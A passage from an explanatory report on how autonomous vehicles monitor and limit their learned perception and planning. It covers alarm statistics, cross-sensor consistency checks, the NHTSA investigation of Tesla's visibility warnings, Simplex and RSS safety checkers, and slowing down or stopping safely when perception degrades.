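The usual score for such a monitor is the AUROC, the chance that a random frame with a miss gets a higher alarm value than a random frame without one. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. On nuScenes, TRIM scored 0.704, against 0.686 for the same method on single frames, 0.617 for distance from familiar frames and 0.436 for confidence. The table shows what an AUROC of 0.704 means in practice. Its last two columns are calculated from the share of test frames that contained a miss, which was 15 per cent.

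| Frames with a miss that TRIM flags | Frames without a miss that it also flags | All frames with an alarm | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 28% | 27% |
| 80% | 50% | 55% | 22% |
| 90% | 64% | 68% | 20% |
| 95% | 76% | 79% | 18% |

At the strictest setting, the alarm is on four-fifths of the time and is right only slightly more often than an alarm that never switches off, so no vehicle could use it to decide when to slow down. Yatbaz and colleagues present TRIM as an additional signal that takes little computation, not as a safety mechanism on its own. The final network takes 0.16 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

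Using more past frames helps somewhat. In a version that read three layers, going from one frame to eight (3.5 seconds) cut the false-alarm rate at 95 per cent detection from 83 to 77 per cent. TRIM also predicted misses half a second ahead about as well as it identified current ones, though this may only be because misses tend to last.

Some newer driving models produce a written explanation as well as a planned path, and a monitor can check both. *Lost in Fog* (2026) added noise to camera images and raised an alarm whenever the explanation changed. With mild noise, the alarm caught 78.7 per cent of the cases in which the planned path moved by more than 5 metres, and it went off in 4.1 per cent of harmless cases. These figures look far better than TRIM's, but they depend on comparing the explanation for each noisy image with the one for a clean copy, which a vehicle on the road does not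 have. The paper suggests comparing explanations from consecutive frames instead, but leaves that for future work.

### Checking against time and physics

Real objects obey physical limits that false ones may break. If the detector places a car 30 metres ahead and then 20 metres ahead a tenth of a second later, the gap would have closed at 360 km/h, so at least one position is wrong. A solid object also blocks the laser, so a lidar should receive no points from the road directly behind it. If the object is false and made of injected points, the lidar may still receive points from that stretch of road.

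Such rules need no training data and engineers can read them, but real events can look implausible too. A pedestrian who steps out from between two parked cars appears suddenly, as a ghost would. The monitor therefore has to track which areas were just hidden and accept sudden arrivals only from there. This check offers little protection against an attacker who places the ghost at the edge of a hidden area, such as beside a parked van.

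Slow errors are harder to catch than sudden ones. At 10 frames per second, a check that tolerates 5 centimetres of unexplained movement per frame will accept a false vehicle position that drifts by 4 centimetres per frame, and after ten seconds the position is 4 metres off. Rahul Bulusu notes in *SoK: Resilience and Fault Tolerance in Cyber-Physical Systems* that attackers have shaped false data to match the noise that the software allows for.

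A monitor's ability to detect an attack also depends on whether it uses raw detections or finished tracks. In the analysis by Zhang and colleagues, tracking can make an intermittent attack continuous, so a false object may appear smooth and believable in the finished tracks. The raw detections still contain the gaps that could expose it.

### Comparing the sensors with each other

A cross-modal consistency check compares what different modalities report about the same place or object. For distance, Zhou and colleagues suggest dividing the difference between the camera's and the radar's estimates by the sum of their uncertainties:

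e = |d_c − d_r| / (σ_c + σ_r + ε)

Here d_c and d_r are the two distances, σ_c and σ_r are their uncertainties, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the radar estimates that a car is 40 metres away, with an uncertainty of 0.5 metres, and the camera estimates 42 metres, with an uncertainty of 4 metres. Then e is 2 ÷ 4.5, or about 0.4, which is normal. If glare leads the camera network to estimate 58 metres with the same stated uncertainty, e rises to 18 ÷ 4.5 = 4, a clear sign that something is wrong.

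The value of e depends on how accurately the network estimates its uncertainty. A network that detected the glare and raised its uncertainty to 12 metres would give e = 18 ÷ 12.5, or about 1.4, and a monitor with a limit of 3 would not raise an alarm. The vehicle should therefore treat a jump in σ_c as a warning even when e is low. If the network is overconfident, ordinary errors of a few metres produce large values of e and can trigger false alarms.

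The same weakness helps the frustum attack described earlier, in which false lidar points at 25 metres lie in front of a real car at 30. If the camera's distance estimate is uncertain by 3 metres and the lidar's by 0.1, the 5-metre gap gives an e of only 5 ÷ 3.1, or 1.6. Comparing motion as well as distance makes such attacks harder. Zhou and colleagues propose checking the radial velocity measured by the radar against the motion visible in the images.

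Comparing sensors' estimates can reveal errors only if the estimates don't already depend on each other. Some fusion models use radar to guide the camera's depth estimate, so a false radar distance could shift the camera's estimate towards the same wrong value and hide the disagreement. Separate detectors avoid this problem. In *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), a test vehicle ran one network on camera images and another on lidar points, and a monitor compared the two lists of objects within a safety zone around the vehicle. A second monitor looked for unfamiliar camera images. In the scenario described, the first monitor detected a contradiction between the two lists, but one scenario isn't enough to estimate a detection rate or a false-alarm rate.

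Comparing the sensors' outputs cannot reveal an error that all the sensors share, whether slush or an attacker causes it. Sensors can also disagree when they are all working properly. For example, a camera can detect a traffic cone that returns almost no radar echo. The monitor must therefore account for what each sensor should detect at a given distance and in given weather before it treats a missing detection as evidence of an error.

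### Which sensor is wrong?

In the glare example, e would still be 4 if the camera were right and the radar wrong, because the formula uses only the size of the difference between the two distances. A third modality can indicate which sensor is wrong. With only two, the vehicle needs other evidence, and the most obvious source is the recent past.

If the camera and radar both placed a car 45 metres ahead half a second ago, with the gap closing at 10 m/s, the car should now be 40 metres ahead. If the radar now measures 40 metres and the camera estimates 58, the camera is more likely to be wrong. Hard braking by the car ahead would have little effect on this test, because braking at 7 m/s² changes the expected distance by less than a metre in half a second.

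Zhou and colleagues describe a more general version, in which a small network predicts the current fused features from earlier frames and the vehicle's own motion. Software compares each sensor's new features with the prediction and flags the sensor that deviates more as suspect.

The prediction is only as reliable as the earlier frames it is based on. If the camera has been drifting for ten seconds, the fused history already includes the drift, and the radar may be the sensor that seems to deviate. A pedestrian who has just stepped out has no history to compare against. For new objects, the vehicle may be unable to tell which sensor is right and have to assume the more dangerous possibility.

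### Shifting weight between sensors

A monitor does not have to produce a yes-or-no alarm. Zhou and colleagues found that moderate blur already does serious damage to camera-radar models, and a monitor that waits for strong evidence of a failed camera would let that damage through. They propose adjusting each sensor's influence continuously. A small network would take in the two uncertainties, the consistency between the sensors and the deviations from the prediction, and turn them into a reliability score for each sensor. With scores s_c and s_r, the camera's weight is

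w_c = exp(s_c) / (exp(s_c) + exp(s_r))

and the radar gets the rest. With both scores at 1, each sensor has a weight of 0.5. If the camera's score falls to −1, its weight drops to 0.12.

Zhou and colleagues suggest separate weights for each image region, object or grid cell, because a camera may be unreliable in only part of its view. If low sun spoils a fifth of the image, for example, the radar can dominate around the glare while the vehicle keeps using the sharp remainder. Giving the whole camera one low weight would lose its information about traffic lights and lane markings, which the radar cannot replace.

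The developer would train the reliability network on clean data, damaged data and data with one sensor missing. For each example, the developer would run a camera-only, a radar-based and a fused perception path, measure the error of each, and train the network to give the highest score to the path with the lowest error. When a sensor becomes useless, the vehicle could use these scores to switch to another perception path.

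Zhou and colleagues say they have not tested any of this. The idea is credible because SARFusion's router, described earlier, does a similar job for camera and lidar and improved detection in simulated fog. But the camera-radar models that Zhou and colleagues studied detect little without a good camera image, and giving the radar more weight does not help if the radar path cannot find pedestrians. The researchers also want such designs tested on kinds of damage absent from training, since otherwise the network may only have learned to recognize the developers' own simulations.

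Reweighting also gives an attacker a new target. Someone who controls the radar could shine a bright light at the camera to lower its weight, which would increase the effect of the false radar data. Setting a minimum weight for each sensor would reduce this risk but would always let some bad data through.

### Why most alarms are false

Sensor corruption is rare and monitors check constantly, so even a very accurate monitor can raise far more false alarms than real ones. A monitor that checks ten times a second performs 36,000 checks an hour. If it raises a false alarm in 1 check out of 100,000, it averages 0.36 false alarms an hour. If real corruption occurs once in 1,000 hours, the vehicle gets 360 false alarms for each real one.

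The table repeats the calculation for other rates. It assumes that the monitor catches every real case and raises one alarm for it.

| False alarms per check | Time between false alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 seconds | 0.003% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 0.3% |
| 1 in 10 million | 278 hours | 22% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 27,800 hours | 97% |

None of the monitors described above comes close to even the second row. At its most lenient setting in the earlier table, TRIM flags 24 per cent of frames in which no object was missed, which is 24,000 times too many. The comparison is a little unfair, because TRIM is designed to detect missed objects, which are common, rather than corrupted sensors. But most missed objects are harmless, so a vehicle that reacted to all of them would hardly move.

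How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what the vehicle does about them. Easing off the accelerator for a second every three hours would bother nobody, but stopping in a motorway lane that often would be dangerous. *Physical AI* therefore recommends that developers evaluate missed failures, false alarms, warning time and the drawbacks of intervening together. The survey also notes that if the vehicle slows after an alarm and nothing happens, the alarm was not necessarily false, since slowing may have prevented a crash. Developers need independent evidence, such as a replay with labelled objects, to determine whether the alarm was false.

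### Waiting for the alarm to persist

The vehicle can ignore an alarm until it has lasted for several checks, but this filters out fewer false alarms than it would if they were independent. False alarms are correlated, as missed detections are. A wet road that reflects headlights and causes a false alarm will cause another a tenth of a second later. Three in a row at 1 in 100,000 each would have a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, or about once in three million years of driving, only if they were independent.

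Suppose a false alarm begins in 1 check out of 100,000, and each further check repeats it with probability 0.8. The chance that it lasts for three checks is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent. The three-check rule then only increases the time between false alarms from 2.8 hours to 4.3. To reduce false alarms to one in about 1,000 hours, the monitor would have to wait for 28 checks in a row, a delay of 2.7 seconds. At 50 km/h the vehicle travels 37 metres in that time, nearly the distance to the pedestrian in the opening example.

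*Evidence of Absence* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a different kind of warning system, which uses microphones to pick up approaching vehicles before they come into view. The basic version detected every hidden vehicle, on average 2.3 seconds ahead, but raised 350 false alarms per hour when there was no hazard. Requiring a sustained signal cut this to 185 and lowered detection to 88 per cent. If the false alarms had been independent of one another, they would have fallen much further. A better decision rule reached 107 an hour with the same detection rate and an average warning of 1.7 seconds. The hazard-free recordings totalled about six minutes, so the hourly rates are rough.

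Requiring different kinds of monitor to agree is more promising than waiting to see whether an alarm persists. A wet road may disturb the camera's uncertainty estimate for several seconds, but it is less likely to disturb the comparison between radar and lidar at the same time. But the agreement rule misses any problem that only one monitor can detect. A vehicle could use both rules in stages, reacting mildly to the first alarm and more strongly once the alarm persists or a second monitor confirms it.

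### The investigation of Tesla's visibility warnings

The largest public case about a perception monitor is the US investigation into Tesla mentioned at the start. It concerns a camera-based driver-assistance system, not a driverless vehicle. In October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). On March 18, 2026, the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis (EA26002) covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles.

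The suspected defect is in the software behind Tesla's visibility warnings, which NHTSA calls the degradation detection system. Tesla introduced the system in 2021, when the company began to drop radar. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash, in the crashes reviewed. The agency is also examining six more recent incidents, in addition to the nine crashes already on its list.

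Tesla began work on an update in June 2024, one day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling kept it from identifying such crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated July 2, names glare, fog and airborne dust as the conditions of concern. NHTSA asks how long the system takes to recognize each condition and then to alert the driver, what confidence threshold triggers an alert, and how many true and false positives the software produces. It also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. The letter does not give Tesla's reason. Frequent false alarms may have been the reason,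 since drivers learn to ignore a chime that is usually wrong, but a quieter alert also makes drivers more likely to miss a real warning.

Tesla's answers were due on August 12. As of early December 2026, the investigation still appears to be open, with no recall or closure reported. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* notes that the agency typically completes this stage within 18 months, which would be by September 2027, and then closes the case or seeks a recall.

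If the suspicion is correct, the case shows a weakness of self-diagnosis with only one type of sensor. The monitor depends on the same cameras as the detector, so glare that hides a car ahead can also hide the evidence that something is wrong. Radar could have provided an independent check for the car ahead. The agency has asked Tesla about an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us".

The case does not show that a multi-sensor vehicle would have avoided these crashes. Such a vehicle's software might have discarded the radar echo, as the camera-radar detectors tested by Zhou and colleagues do when the camera proposes no object. The nine crashes also do not show how often the warning worked, because nobody has published how many drivers it alerted in time. The counts and delays that NHTSA requested would help determine this, but Tesla can ask the agency to keep them confidential.

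## How can simpler components limit what the AI may do?

Judging whether a planned motion is dangerous can be much easier than judging whether perception is right. Suppose the planner in the opening example wants to continue at 50 km/h. If a simple component determines that something solid is in the lane 25 metres ahead and that the vehicle needs 21 metres to stop, it can reject the plan and brake. It doesn't have to identify the object as a pedestrian. Engineers call such a component a safety checker.

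The main argument for a checker is that engineers can verify it. They can analyse a short program completely, including its worst case, but nobody can prove that a network with millions of learned weights will detect every pedestrian. The checker only has to recognize dangerous motion and replace it with something safer, so it doesn't need to drive well.

### From Simplex to two channels

In a doer/checker pair, the doer proposes a motion and the checker accepts or rejects it. When the checker rejects a motion, the vehicle needs a safe one to replace it. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001, a second, simpler controller supplies the safe motion. A monitor switches to this controller before the vehicle reaches a state that the controller can't handle. For example, a controller that can only brake, at 7 m/s², needs 14 metres to stop the vehicle from 50 km/h. If the monitor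 switches only when an obstacle is 10 metres away, the vehicle hits it at 26 km/h.

Other designs alter the proposed motion instead of replacing the controller. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes SafetyNet, whose rule-based layer changes a network's planned path if the vehicle could not physically follow it, or if it would break a traffic rule or probably end in a collision. Some researchers instead check the path with vision-language models, which interpret images in words. SafetyNet does not use them because they can be slow and can hallucinate. They are also as hard to verify as the planner they would check.

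The computer that runs the checker can fail too. PRYSTINE, a European research project, compared several arrangements in *Development and Experimental Validation of High Performance Embedded Intelligence* (2021). In its version of Simplex, every command passes through one safety controller, so the whole system can fail if that controller does. The project therefore advises against Simplex for vehicles at Level 3 or above.

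Its main alternative, 1oo2D ("one out of two with diagnostics"), uses two channels. Each channel has two powerful processors that run the AI and a safety processor that compares their results. The safety processors also exchange regular signals, and if the active channel fails, the other takes over. This design needs six processors, while Simplex needs two. A cheaper hybrid replaces the second channel with a single powerful processor, for a total of four, but the vehicle may then be able to keep driving only briefly after a failure.

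Comparing two AI results is harder than comparing two sums. If one network plans to pass a parked van on the left and the other plans to stop behind it, the comparison registers an error even though both plans are safe. Identical networks will agree more often, but they will also miss the same pedestrians. A rule-based checker avoids this problem because it tests each motion against a limit rather than against another network's answer.

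### A rule for following distance

The best-known set of limits is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Mobileye published in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. It turns five common-sense rules, such as "do not hit someone from behind", into formulas. The minimum gap to a car ahead that is travelling in the same direction is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

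where

- v_r is the speed of the rear vehicle and v_f the speed of the car in front
- ρ is the rear vehicle's response time
- a is the most it may accelerate during that time
- b_min is the least it will brake afterwards
- b_max is the hardest braking it expects from the car in front.

If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 6 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 metres before it brakes and 36.75 metres while braking from 21 m/s. The front car needs 25 metres to stop. The minimum gap is therefore 10.25 + 36.75 − 25 = 22 metres.

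When the gap falls below the minimum, the rear vehicle must respond within ρ and then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. If it has stopped, it must not set off. This provably prevents rear-end collisions, because every dangerous situation begins at a safe gap, and from there the required response always ends in either another safe gap or a standstill without a collision. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later applied formal verification to the distance rules, including the rule for cars driving towards each other.

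The parameter values determine how cautiously the vehicle drives. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the vehicle needs a gap of 27 metres instead of 22 to guarantee safety. If b_max is infinite, the vehicle treats every car ahead as stationary and keeps a gap of 47 metres, which Mobileye says would prevent normal traffic flow. The company wants regulators to set the values.

### When the rule gets the wrong numbers

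The proof assumes that the vehicle has accurate values for the gap and both speeds. The table shows what happens in the example when it doesn't. In each case, the vehicle follows at the smallest gap the rule allows, and the lead car suddenly brakes at 8 m/s².

| What perception reports | Gap the rule requires | True gap it accepts | Speed difference on impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct gap and speed | 22 m | 22 m | No impact |
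| The lead car 10 m too far away | 22 m | 12 m | 30 km/h |
| The lead car 2 m/s too fast | 16.8 m | 16.8 m | 29 km/h |
| No lead car | None | Any | Depends on when the car reappears |

An error of 2 m/s in the lead car's speed is thus nearly as dangerous as an error of 10 metres in its distance. If perception misses the car, the formula cannot be applied and the vehicle may accelerate.

A vehicle can crash if its perception briefly loses the car ahead. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) removed the lead car from perception for more than 0.4 seconds while a vehicle followed it on a highway. The following vehicle crashed in 27.3 per cent of runs. These crashes happened after the lead car had reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object. Braking began 0.6 seconds late on average, and a vehicle at 20 m/s travels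 12 metres in that time. There were fewer crashes in stop-and-go traffic, but the gap shrank to less than a metre in 34.6 per cent of runs, compared with 2.3 per cent when perception worked.

A vehicle can allow for perception errors if their maximum size is known. If perception may place the lead car up to 10 metres too far away, the vehicle can subtract 10 metres from every reported gap, which in the example means following at a reported 32 metres. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) tested a more refined version in simulation, using data on past errors to work out which true situations could have produced each perception output. The vehicle drove safely in all 54 scenarios with perfect perception, but in only 9 with learned perception. The correction made the vehicle drive safely in 33 of the other 45. In the remaining 12, the perception errors fell outside the range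 estimated from the data, so the safety guarantee did not apply.

### A checker with its own obstacle detector

A margin for error can't restore a pedestrian who is missing from the object list, so the checker needs its own way to detect obstacles. In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) designed such a checker, which they first called Synergistic Redundancy. They reviewed official reports on four fatal crashes that involved automated driving. In three, the system never detected the obstacle. In the fourth, it kept reclassifying a pedestrian and ended up ignoring them.

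Their design has two layers. The mission layer is Apollo, which uses learned perception and does all the normal driving. The safety layer uses only lidar and works in four steps:

1. It goes up each vertical column of lidar points and measures the slope from one point to the next. On a flat road the slope is close to zero, and on the back of a car it is nearly vertical. Where the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, an obstacle begins.
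2. It checks whether Apollo's object list covers each obstacle.
3. If an obstacle is missing from the list, it calculates whether the vehicle could hit it before coming to a stop.
4. If so, it brakes.

The slope test needs no training and does not classify anything. Because it is pure geometry, Bansal and colleagues could derive the smallest object that it is certain to detect at each distance. From that distance follows a speed below which the vehicle can always stop in time:

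v_max = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

Here a is the vehicle's braking deceleration, L is the computing delay and D is the available stopping distance. With a = 7.5 m/s² and L = 0.01 s, they calculated a speed limit of 17.71 m/s (64 km/h) for an obstacle 0.75 metres high, about the height of a saloon car's rear. This corresponds to a D of about 21 metres.

The researchers tested the slope detector on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo cars. Of 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk, it detected 7,402 by the automatic criteria. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the detector had found those too. They attributed 153 of the apparent misses to inaccurate labels, and in the other 10 the detector had split one vehicle into two boxes. Zero misses is a good result, but many of the labelled obstacles are the same objects in successive frames, so the test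 covers far fewer than 7,565 separate encounters.

Bansal and colleagues simulated Apollo approaching a car in its lane from 10 to 100 metres away at 5 to 40 m/s, with 800 runs per configuration. They deleted the car from the object list that Apollo passed to the safety layer. Below 17.71 m/s, the outcomes were the same as for a vehicle that braked fully from the first instant. Some of these runs still ended in a crash, because no vehicle can stop from 15 m/s in 10 metres. Above the 17.71 m/s limit, the safety layer had more crashes than immediate braking did.

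The guarantee has narrow limits:

- It covers only objects that the AI fails to detect. If Apollo detects a deer and still plans a path that hits it, the safety layer does not intervene.
- It covers only obstacles that stand still or move away.
- The obstacle must be tall enough, and the laser pulses must return from it. Very dark or mirror-like surfaces can break this condition.
- It excludes attacks on the lidar.

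The pedestrian at dusk falls outside the guarantee for two separate reasons. They are walking across the road, and their coat may return too few pulses. The safety layer would brake if it detected them, but nobody has proved that it would detect them in time.

The speed limit also depends on the weather. Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze cuts lidar range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. For a 100-metre lidar, the formula gives a limit of about 44 km/h in haze and 13 km/h in dense fog. The delay of 0.01 seconds is also optimistic, because in their own measurements the safety layer took up to 0.048 seconds to compute, not counting the wait for new lidar data. If that wait adds a tenth of a second, the clear-weather limit drops to about 60 km/h.

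### Does the checker repeat the AI's mistakes?

The main objection to safety checkers, that a checker fed by the same sensors as the AI inherits the same errors, is correct for a checker that reads the AI's own object list. That checker can catch a bad plan, such as driving into a pedestrian the AI has detected, but not an object the AI has missed. Designers can make the checker's input more independent in several ways. The table shows which causes of a missed obstacle each kind of checker can catch.

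| What the checker uses | Object unlike the training data | Glare in the cameras | Fog or an attack that removes lidar points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's object list | No | No | No |
| A second learned detector on the same sensors | Sometimes | No | No |
| A geometric test on lidar data | Yes, if the object is tall enough | Yes | No |
| A radar test for any solid object | Yes, if the echo is strong enough | Yes | Often |

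A second learned detector is the least independent check on the AI, especially if the two share training data. A geometric test has other weaknesses, such as missing low objects, but it doesn't depend on training data. It can detect both an overturned lorry and a fallen tree because each produces a steep change in slope. The test still fails if the lidar fails.

Separate sensors address that failure. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a small rover whose learned controller uses the cameras, while its safety monitor and simple controller use the lidar. The safety software reduces the lidar data to three distances, one straight ahead and one at 45 degrees on each side. No camera problem can affect this software. But if a sensor is reserved for the checker, the AI can't use it, so the AI drives less well and needs correcting more often. On a road vehicle,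 it makes more sense to let both use the lidar and to give the checker radar as well. The checker then remains useful in fog, although radar detects pedestrians poorly.

### When the checker brakes for nothing

A checker with its own detector adds its own false alarms. The slope test can't distinguish a cardboard box from a concrete block, and it has no information about where the lanes are. Perception Simplex may therefore brake for a car that is safely parked beside the road.

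*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reduced this needless braking by letting the checker use some of the AI's outputs. Safety standards normally forbid this because an AI error could then disable the check. The paper derives that the checker may use an output that neither feeds into the AI's obstacle detection nor depends on it, such as the position of the lane markings. The checker may not use anything upstream of obstacle detection, such as the output of a noise filter, because if the filter wrongly deleted a pedestrian's lidar points, both the AI and the checker would miss the pedestrian.

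Using the lane positions, the checker brakes for an obstacle the AI missed in the vehicle's own lane, eases off the accelerator for one in the next lane, and ignores the rest. In ten simulated runs past an obstacle in the next lane, Perception Simplex finished the route once and Synergistic Simplex finished it seven times, and neither hit anything. When the obstacle was in the vehicle's own lane, the unprotected AI crashed in all ten runs, while both checkers stopped the vehicle in time in every run.

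The checker can also send the planner the location of the missing obstacle and let it plan again, instead of braking at once. In a separate simulator, the vehicle completed 29 of 39 runs this way, usually by changing lanes early.

These tests used stationary obstacles in clear weather and assumed that no sensor failed and that the lane positions were correct. The last assumption is the weakest because the lane positions and the object list came from the same network, so glare or an attack could corrupt both, even though neither depends on the other. In the paper's analysis of this case, if every error has a 50 per cent chance of passing from one component to the next, the chance of an unsafe plan is 75 per cent without a checker, 62.5 per cent with Synergistic Simplex and 50 per cent with Perception Simplex. Reducing needless braking therefore means accepting less protection against combined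 errors.

*Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) extends the architecture from cars to air taxis, using a similar geometric lidar check to detect obstacles on the landing site.

### Checking an end-to-end network

With an end-to-end network, there may be no object list to check. Many such networks do produce intermediate outputs, because developers use them for training and debugging. Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, built a checker that uses four of them:

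| Output | What the checker can use it for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Detected objects | Yielding to pedestrians, keeping a distance from cars | Misses unfamiliar objects |
| Map of the scene from above | Stopping at red lights | Comes from the same learned features |
| Radar returns | Detecting solid objects of any type and measuring their speed | Weak echoes from some objects |
| Planned path | Ignoring objects beside the path | Depends on the planner being checked |

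If a network lacks these outputs, developers can add them without changing how it drives, but an added output may not match what the network relies on. The network may steer around an object that never appears in its list, or list a pedestrian and drive at them anyway. The checker can help in the second case.

The guard leaves the network unchanged and limits only its final command. It expresses acceleration and braking as one number from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full throttle). Five rules each set a limit. They cover obstacles on the path, speed, red lights, pedestrians and steering in fast turns. The obstacle rule uses a stopping distance similar to the one in RSS. The vehicle then executes the permitted command closest to the one the network proposed. If the network proposes 0.6 and the strictest rule allows at most −0.3, the vehicle applies −0.3 and keeps the proposed steering.

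Patiño Idarraga and colleagues tested the guard on TransFuser v6, a network that uses cameras, lidar and radar. They ran each of 100 routes with unfamiliar hazards three times in simulation, and the table shows the share of runs with each outcome.

| Outcome | Network alone | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Route completed cleanly | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Hit a pedestrian | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Hit a fixed object | 15.0% | 7.7% |
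| Hit a vehicle | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Drove too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

The guard roughly halved collisions with pedestrians and fixed objects. The difference for vehicles was only about 14 collisions against 10, which could be due to chance. On familiar routes, clean completions fell slightly, from 93.3 to 92.3 per cent, because the guard sometimes intervened when the network was driving safely.

The guard helps partly because it can brake for a radar echo without first classifying the object. In one run, the network accelerated towards a wall painted to look like open road. The object detector did not recognize the wall, but the radar picked up its echo and the guard braked. On real roads, radar also picks up harmless metal objects. The guard filters out those beside the planned path, but a metal plate in the lane could still make it brake.

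The guard can block a dangerous command, but it can't find a better route. When the network steered into the oncoming lane, no permitted command would move the car forward, so the guard stopped it there. The simulation counted this as a timeout, not a collision. On a real road, oncoming traffic might have hit the stopped car.

According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), most published end-to-end driving systems are still backed by better benchmark scores rather than formal guarantees, and a practical system will probably need components that monitor or limit the learned planner while it drives.

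At least one major supplier has adopted this arrangement. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), a survey, reports that Nvidia's design with Mercedes runs an end-to-end model beside more conventional, deterministic driving software that acts as a guardrail. Mobileye's RSS can play a similar role, since its rules apply to the vehicle's motion regardless of how the planner produces it. Mobileye's guardian, described earlier, also checks another system's proposal before the vehicle uses it.

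To test whether such a guardrail depends on the learned model's object list, a developer can delete a pedestrian from that list in simulation and check whether the vehicle still brakes.

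## What should the vehicle do when it cannot trust its perception?

Most alarms from a perception monitor are false, so a vehicle that stopped for every one would be dangerous. But an alarm may also mean that the vehicle can no longer detect a pedestrian in time. Designers therefore use graded degradation, in which the vehicle first slows down, then avoids certain manoeuvres, and finally ends the trip. The last step is a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that the vehicle reaches when it can no longer drive normally.

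### Matching speed to detection range

A vehicle with reduced perception can slow down until it is able to stop within the distance at which detection is still reliable. The distance it covers while reacting, plus its braking distance, must fit within that range D:

v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ D

Here t is the reaction time and a is the braking deceleration. Solving for v gives the same speed limit formula as for Perception Simplex, with t in place of the computing delay. The table uses a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, with braking at 6 m/s² on a dry road and 4 m/s² on a wet one.

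| Reliable range | Highest speed, dry road | Highest speed, wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 101 km/h | 84 km/h |
| 40 m | 69 km/h | 58 km/h |
| 20 m | 46 km/h | 39 km/h |
| 10 m | 30 km/h | 26 km/h |

If the range drops from 40 to 20 metres and the vehicle stays at 69 km/h, it hits a stationary obstacle at 56 km/h. Slowing from 69 to 46 km/h at a gentle 2 m/s² takes about three seconds and 50 metres, and the vehicle is driving too fast for its range throughout. It should therefore start slowing when fog begins to thicken, before its range has dropped.

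Detection range depends on the object. A lidar that detects a car at 80 metres may detect a person in a dark coat only at 40, and the vehicle should base its speed on the lower figure wherever people may be walking. The formula also assumes that the obstacle is stationary. If a car approaches at the same speed and brakes equally hard, each vehicle has only half the range to stop in, so a 40-metre range allows 46 km/h instead of 69. Parked vehicles shorten the range even when every sensor works, as in the Santa Monica collision.

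Regulators in a UN group working on automated lane keeping have also discussed ways to adapt speed when detection range or braking is impaired, according to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs.

### What each response requires

The vehicle can use a response only if the parts that response depends on still work. The table lists six responses, from mildest to most drastic, with the equipment each needs.

| Response | What must still work | What the designer must duplicate |
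|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Forward detection at short range, brakes | Forward sensing, with a second modality |
| Increase gaps | Distance and speed of the vehicle ahead | The source of forward distance, such as radar beside lidar |
| Restrict manoeuvres | Sensing in the directions the vehicle still uses | Little, if the vehicle can avoid the blind direction |
| Leave the road type | Nearly all driving functions, for minutes | A complete channel, with its own computer and power |
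| Pull over | Sensing ahead, beside and behind, localization, steering, brakes | Side and rear sensing, steering, computing, power |
| Stop in lane | Brakes, enough steering to hold the lane, power | Brakes, basic steering and a small separate controller |

A vehicle can compensate for late or imprecise measurements by leaving a longer gap to the car ahead. The 2021 text of UN Regulation 157, which Lexploria reproduces, requires an automated lane-keeping system travelling at 60 km/h to stay at least 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, behind the car ahead. If a fault delays perception by another half second, the vehicle travels 8.3 metres further before it reacts, so the gap should grow to 35 metres.

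When a vehicle loses perception in only one area, it can restrict its manoeuvres with little disruption. For example, a vehicle that has lost its left rear sensors can stay out of the left lane. But if it loses all its cameras, it can no longer read traffic lights anywhere.

Stopping in lane needs the least perception. A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 3 m/s² stops in 32 metres and under five seconds. If the planner stores a stopping path with every new plan, a simple controller can follow the latest stopping path after the main computer fails, using inertial sensors to hold direction. A heading error of one degree moves the vehicle only about half a metre sideways over those 32 metres. However, the controller would not detect anyone who stepped into the path.

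Which components a designer must duplicate therefore depends on how far the vehicle has to drive after a fault. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* tests this in a model of a driverless vehicle with 18 components, eight of them sensors. Removing sensors one at a time created 292 additional cases of inadequate sensing in some direction if the vehicle had to keep driving after a sensor fault, but 73 if it only had to come to a controlled stop. The inputs are invented, so the ratio may be quite different for a real vehicle. The model also leaves out the effects of the extra stops, such as towing and interrupted trips.

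### Why a stop can be dangerous

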